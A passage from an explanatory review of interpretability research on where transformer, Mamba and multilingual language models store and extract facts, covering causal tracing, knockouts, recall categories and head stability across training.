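By this test, the MLP layers matter about as much in Qwen as in LLaMA. Choe and colleagues rely more on their knockout test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They then measured the attributes rate, also counting words with similar meanings. Removing early attention in Qwen lowered this rate substantially, and they conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers.

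That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the athlete study, Pythia-2.8B also needed early attention, but mainly to combine the parts of the name before MLP layers looked up the sport. If Qwen works the same way, restoring an attention output would bring back the name, and the MLP layers would then look up the fact. This would explain why freezing the MLP layers did so much damage in Qwen.

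The researchers tested whether multi-token names caused Qwen's early attention effect by building 100 prompts with single-token subjects. The effect remained, so combining tokens can't be the whole explanation. But a token also attends to itself, so a clean attention output can restore information about the subject to a hidden state scrambled by noise, even when there are no tokens to combine. In all the models they tested this way, the token right after a single-token subject also became more important.

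A similar split between attention and MLP layers appears in LLaDA-8B, the model that fills in masked words. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, restoring layer 0's attention together with MLP layers 1 to 8 recovered as much (0.943) as restoring the early layers completely (0.936), while either part alone recovered less. The general pattern also held in Dream-7B, another model of this kind. Park and Jo found the same secondary attention effect in Dream as in Qwen, and note that Dream's training started from Qwen's weights.

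The family a model derives from seems to predict the attention effect better than any single design feature does. The DeepSeek models based on Qwen show the effect and those based on LLaMA do not. Choe and colleagues compared the size of the MLP layers, the number of attention heads, the type of attention and the vocabulary, and none of them separated the two groups. For example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 heads and Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920, but early attention is prominent in both. The cause could be the training data or procedure, which these comparisons don't cover.

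The number of layers doesn't explain the early attention effects either. Meng and colleagues suggested that GPT-J shows them because it has fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. But GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, showed a clear early attention effect, while GPT-2 Small and Medium, with 12 and 24, did not.

Some models also don't fit the split between model families. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoration pointed to the MLP layers but the knockout pointed to early attention. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Some of these exceptions may be noise, since there were only 100 prompts.

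### Mamba, a model without attention heads

Mamba is a recurrent language model that has neither attention heads nor separate MLP layers. Each of its blocks updates a token's hidden state as follows:

new hidden state = old hidden state + W_o (s ⊗ g)

The vector s carries information from earlier tokens, and the model calculates the gate g from the current token's hidden state alone. The symbol ⊗ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, and W_o is a weight matrix.

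Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b. Instead of adding noise to the subject, they replaced it with another real one (for example, Michael Jordan with Pelé). Again, restoring hidden states had strong effects at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and at the final position in the late layers. Restoring the state at the final position had a negligible effect up to layer 46, but recovered the answer completely after that.

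Restoring s had a strong effect only at the final position, much like restoring attention in GPT-2 XL. MLP layers in transformers have a strong effect only at the last subject token, but no component here did. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.

The multiplication of s and g may explain this. As an invented example, one entry of s might be 2 and the matching entry of g 3 in the clean run, with both 0.1 in the corrupted run. The clean product is 6, but restoring only g gives 0.3 and restoring only s gives 0.2. At the last subject token, a different name changes both vectors, so restoring only one recovers little of the product. At the final position, the word is the same in both runs and g probably differs less, so restoring s can be enough.

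Sharma and colleagues severed one path at a time at Mamba's last subject token. Freezing either s or g considerably reduced the effect of early hidden states, and freezing the whole block's output, which includes both, reduced it most. Recall is therefore not tied to one group of weights in Mamba as clearly as it seems to be in transformers.

ROME also worked in Mamba, where changing any of three weight matrices in a range of early to middle layers gave good results on 2,000 CounterFact facts. For two of the matrices, success on paraphrases fell after about layer 43, shortly before the handover. This drop would occur no matter where the model had stored the original fact, as would the failure of last-layer edits in GPT-J.

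The two-site pattern appears in Mamba, which has no attention heads or MLP layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on them. In any model that processes text from left to right, the whole name is first available at its last token, and information has to move from there to the end of the prompt. Finding both sites in another model is therefore weak evidence that its MLP layers store facts or that its heads extract them. To cover Mamba, the extraction view has to define extraction more broadly, so that any component that mixes information between tokens can perform it.

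### Exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and generic text

Even within one model, the prompts can differ in how the model arrives at its answer. To separate these cases, Saynova and colleagues built a method called PRISM, which sorts completions by three tests:

1. Does the prompt ask for a fact, and is the prediction the right type of answer, such as a place for a birthplace? If not, the completion is generic text. The examples are Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word.
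2. Is the prediction confident, meaning stable across phrasings of the same question? If it appears for only one phrasing, it counts as guesswork.
3. Could the model have used a shortcut? Confident answers about made-up people count as heuristics, since the model can't have memorised anything about them.

The remaining cases are exact recall, where the model gives a correct, confident answer about a well-known subject with no sign of a shortcut. The researchers made separate datasets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because one model may recall a fact that another only guesses.

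They then traced 1,000 examples of each kind and ran the attention knockout that Geva and colleagues had used. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL. The last two columns give roughly how much the prediction's probability fell when the final position could not attend to the subject or to the other tokens, respectively.

| Kind of completion | Where restoring MLP outputs mattered most | Subject blocked | Other tokens blocked |
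|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle layers at the last subject token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristics | No decisive position | Almost none | 20% |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the final position | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the final position | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall produced a clear MLP peak at the last subject token. The tracing results for the two Llama 2 models support the same conclusions. This supports both the storage view and the extraction view, because the early site is most prominent where the model most plausibly recalls a fact.

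Saynova and colleagues also take the missing peak in generic text as evidence that the middle MLP layers are a memory, since these sentences require no memorised fact. That inference is weaker because the subject hardly affects the next word in such sentences, so restoring it could hardly improve the prediction, whatever the MLP layers do.

When the model guesses, the researchers suggest that late MLP layers at the final position raise the answer's probability using both the subject and the relation, without a clear extraction step. When the model relies on heuristics, the answer also seems to come from MLP layers at the final position. Both findings resemble the additive view, in which those layers promote many answers of the right type.

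The GPT-2 XL dataset for exact recall contains 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts, from at most seven relations. The filters miss some shortcuts, and visits to a Wikipedia page only roughly indicate what a model has memorised. Results within each category also depend on the prediction's probability, so part of the contrast between recall and guesswork may reflect the model's confidence.

### How an average can hide two mechanisms

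Saynova and colleagues next mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average trace again peaked in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, even though 67% of the prompts came from categories that show no such peak on their own.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that restoring the middle MLP layers recovers 40% of the lost probability in recall prompts and 5% in the others, and that restoring any other place recovers 5% in every prompt (invented figures). The average at the last subject token is

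0.33 × 40% + 0.67 × 5% ≈ 17%

This is more than three times the 5% found elsewhere, so the plot has a clear peak, but that peak describes only a third of the prompts. The researchers suggest that exact recall may dominate because the model tends to be more confident in those answers.

Averaging over different kinds of prompt can also make two mechanisms look like two steps that every fact passes through. The original traces had an early MLP peak at the last subject token and a smaller late one at the final position. When the prompts are separated by kind, the late MLP peak is much smaller for exact recall than for guesswork and generic text, so some of the late peak in a mixed average may come from prompts that make little use of the early site. Attention's late role is unaffected, since exact recall depends more on attention to the subject than the other kinds do.

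The researchers don't claim to have proved that the original dataset was such a mixture. However, many of its prompts contain possible shortcuts, and 365 of its 1,209 known facts concern subjects so obscure that GPT-2 XL had probably not memorised them.

The categories are also partly visible in traces of single prompts. A small neural network given only the restoration effects at three tokens identified the right category 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing. Traces could therefore help sort prompts before averaging, although this classifier would misplace about a quarter of them.

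An informal student project on GPT-2 XL, posted on an online forum, suggests that the pattern also depends on the kind of text being recalled. The student compared facts ("The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff") with strings that the model can repeat word for word, such as ".co.uk" or "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia". In each prompt, the student added noise to one token and restored hidden states. The important states were at the noised token in earlier layers and at the final position in later ones. The change came at around layers 7 to 13 for strings that weren't ordinary English, 15 to 22 for English phrases, and 25 to 35 for facts.

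This fits the idea that a subject needs many layers of enrichment before the final position can use it, while a fixed string needs few. But the comparison used only about 40 prompts, and the noise was much stronger than in the original traces. The facts were also probably harder for the model than the strings, which could also delay the transfer of information to the final position.

### Facts in several languages

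*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeats the tracing and knockout experiments on three multilingual models, in English and up to ten other languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) process text from left to right, like GPT-2. The third, mT5 (3.7 billion), processes the whole input in an encoder before a decoder generates the answer.

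EuroLLM and mT5 had an early MLP site at the last subject token, but XGLM did not, even in English. In mT5, the site covered all the encoder's layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. Tokens in an encoder can attend in both directions, so the last subject token is not necessarily the first place where the whole name is available.

In all three models, both MLP layers and attention mattered at the late site. Fierro and colleagues measured effects in logits because they found, as Zhang and Nanda had, that probabilities exaggerate the importance of some tokens. In EuroLLM, measuring probabilities would have made attention at the last subject token look more important than the MLP layers at the final position.

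The knockouts only partly supported the idea that information from the other tokens reaches the final position before information about the subject. Subject information again arrived mainly in later layers. But the influence of the other tokens had both an early and a late peak in EuroLLM and mT5, and in XGLM it was strongest in early layers but continued to the last layers.

The clearest difference is in whether attention or MLP layers extract the answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers at the final position often produced the answer as their top token. They might only have been repeating an answer that attention had already extracted, so the researchers counted the cases in which no earlier attention layer had produced it. For most languages, the MLP layers extracted the answer themselves. Attention dominated in English, as in GPT-2 XL, and in mT5, where most of the extraction happened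 through the decoder's attention to the encoder. The extraction view's emphasis on attention may therefore partly reflect its reliance on English prompts.

To find out when language matters, Fierro and colleagues took the final position's hidden state from an English prompt and inserted it at the same layer into a prompt in another language. Suppose that the English prompt asks for France's capital and the Spanish one for Germany's. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the outcome depended on the layer:

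- In the middle layers, the model could still give the Spanish prompt's own answer, "Berlín". The inserted state specified the relation, but not yet the language or the subject.
- Somewhat later, it often answered "Berlin" in English. The inserted state now specified the language too, but the subject still came from the Spanish prompt.
- In the last layers, it answered "Paris", because the inserted state already contained the answer.

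The model rarely answered "París", the Spanish name for Paris. So it selects the output language before it extracts the answer, and an instruction formed in English works on a subject described in Spanish. In mT5, the relation and the language reached the final position at about the same time, so this experiment could not separate them.

These results fit an account in which the subject's hidden state holds a description that is largely independent of language, and a later step turns it into a word. They are hard to reconcile with a head that copies a finished word from that state. The description could already specify Germany's capital, so the MLP layers at the subject may still supply the fact, which the later step would then translate into the language of the prompt.

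### The same facts during training

If a fact has a fixed place in the network, then once the model has learned it, the same components should be used to recall it for the rest of training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Time Course MechInterp* using OLMo-7B, whose developers published many snapshots from its training. They compared 40 snapshots from the first 838 billion tokens with the final model, which was trained on 2,731 billion.

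The researchers used 160 facts covering ten relations. Their method works backwards from the predicted token and keeps the components whose contribution exceeds a threshold. It needs much less computation than causal tracing, but it measures contributions and doesn't test what happens when a component changes. They classified attention heads as general if they contributed to all kinds of tokens, and as answer-specific if they contributed only to the answers of particular facts.

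During training, the number of contributing heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next. Answer-specific heads had only a 48% chance, and 29% of them stopped contributing. Accuracy was much steadier for facts about places, where it first reached 80% after about 104 billion tokens. The model could therefore keep giving the right answer while many of the contributing heads changed.

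The answer-specific heads also differed greatly between the last early snapshot and the final model. The overlap was about 0.2, measured as

overlap = heads in both sets / heads in either set

If each set had 99 heads, only 33 would be in both. Hakimi and colleagues describe that snapshot as the one just before the final model, but more than two-thirds of the training took place between the two. The turnover between neighbouring snapshots is better evidence of how quickly the roles change. Some of this turnover may come from heads whose contributions are close to the threshold, although the researchers report the same overall trends with other reasonable thresholds.

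MLP layers were more stable than attention heads and mostly kept general roles. This would fit the storage view, if facts stay in the MLP layers while the attention heads that retrieve them vary. But the method treats each MLP layer as one unit, so it would miss thousands of neurons exchanging roles inside a layer that contributes to every answer. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that their high threshold for MLP layers, 0.9 compared with 0.1 for heads, may make these layers look more general than they are.

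### Tests on larger models

Work from 2026 still uses small and mid-sized open models. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models from DistilGPT2 to GPT-2 XL and newer ones of similar size. *PRISM Edit* (2026) traces 500 facts that change over time in an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, adding noise separately to the subject and the date. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to models that send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs, so a single layer may have several places where a fact could be stored.

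GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that Meng and colleagues included in 2022, appears to be the only model much above 14 billion parameters with a published test of this pattern. Size could matter, since Pythia-6.9B moved more subject information through the relation's tokens than Pythia-2.8B did. For the largest current models, both the early site and the role of attention in extraction are still extrapolated from smaller models.
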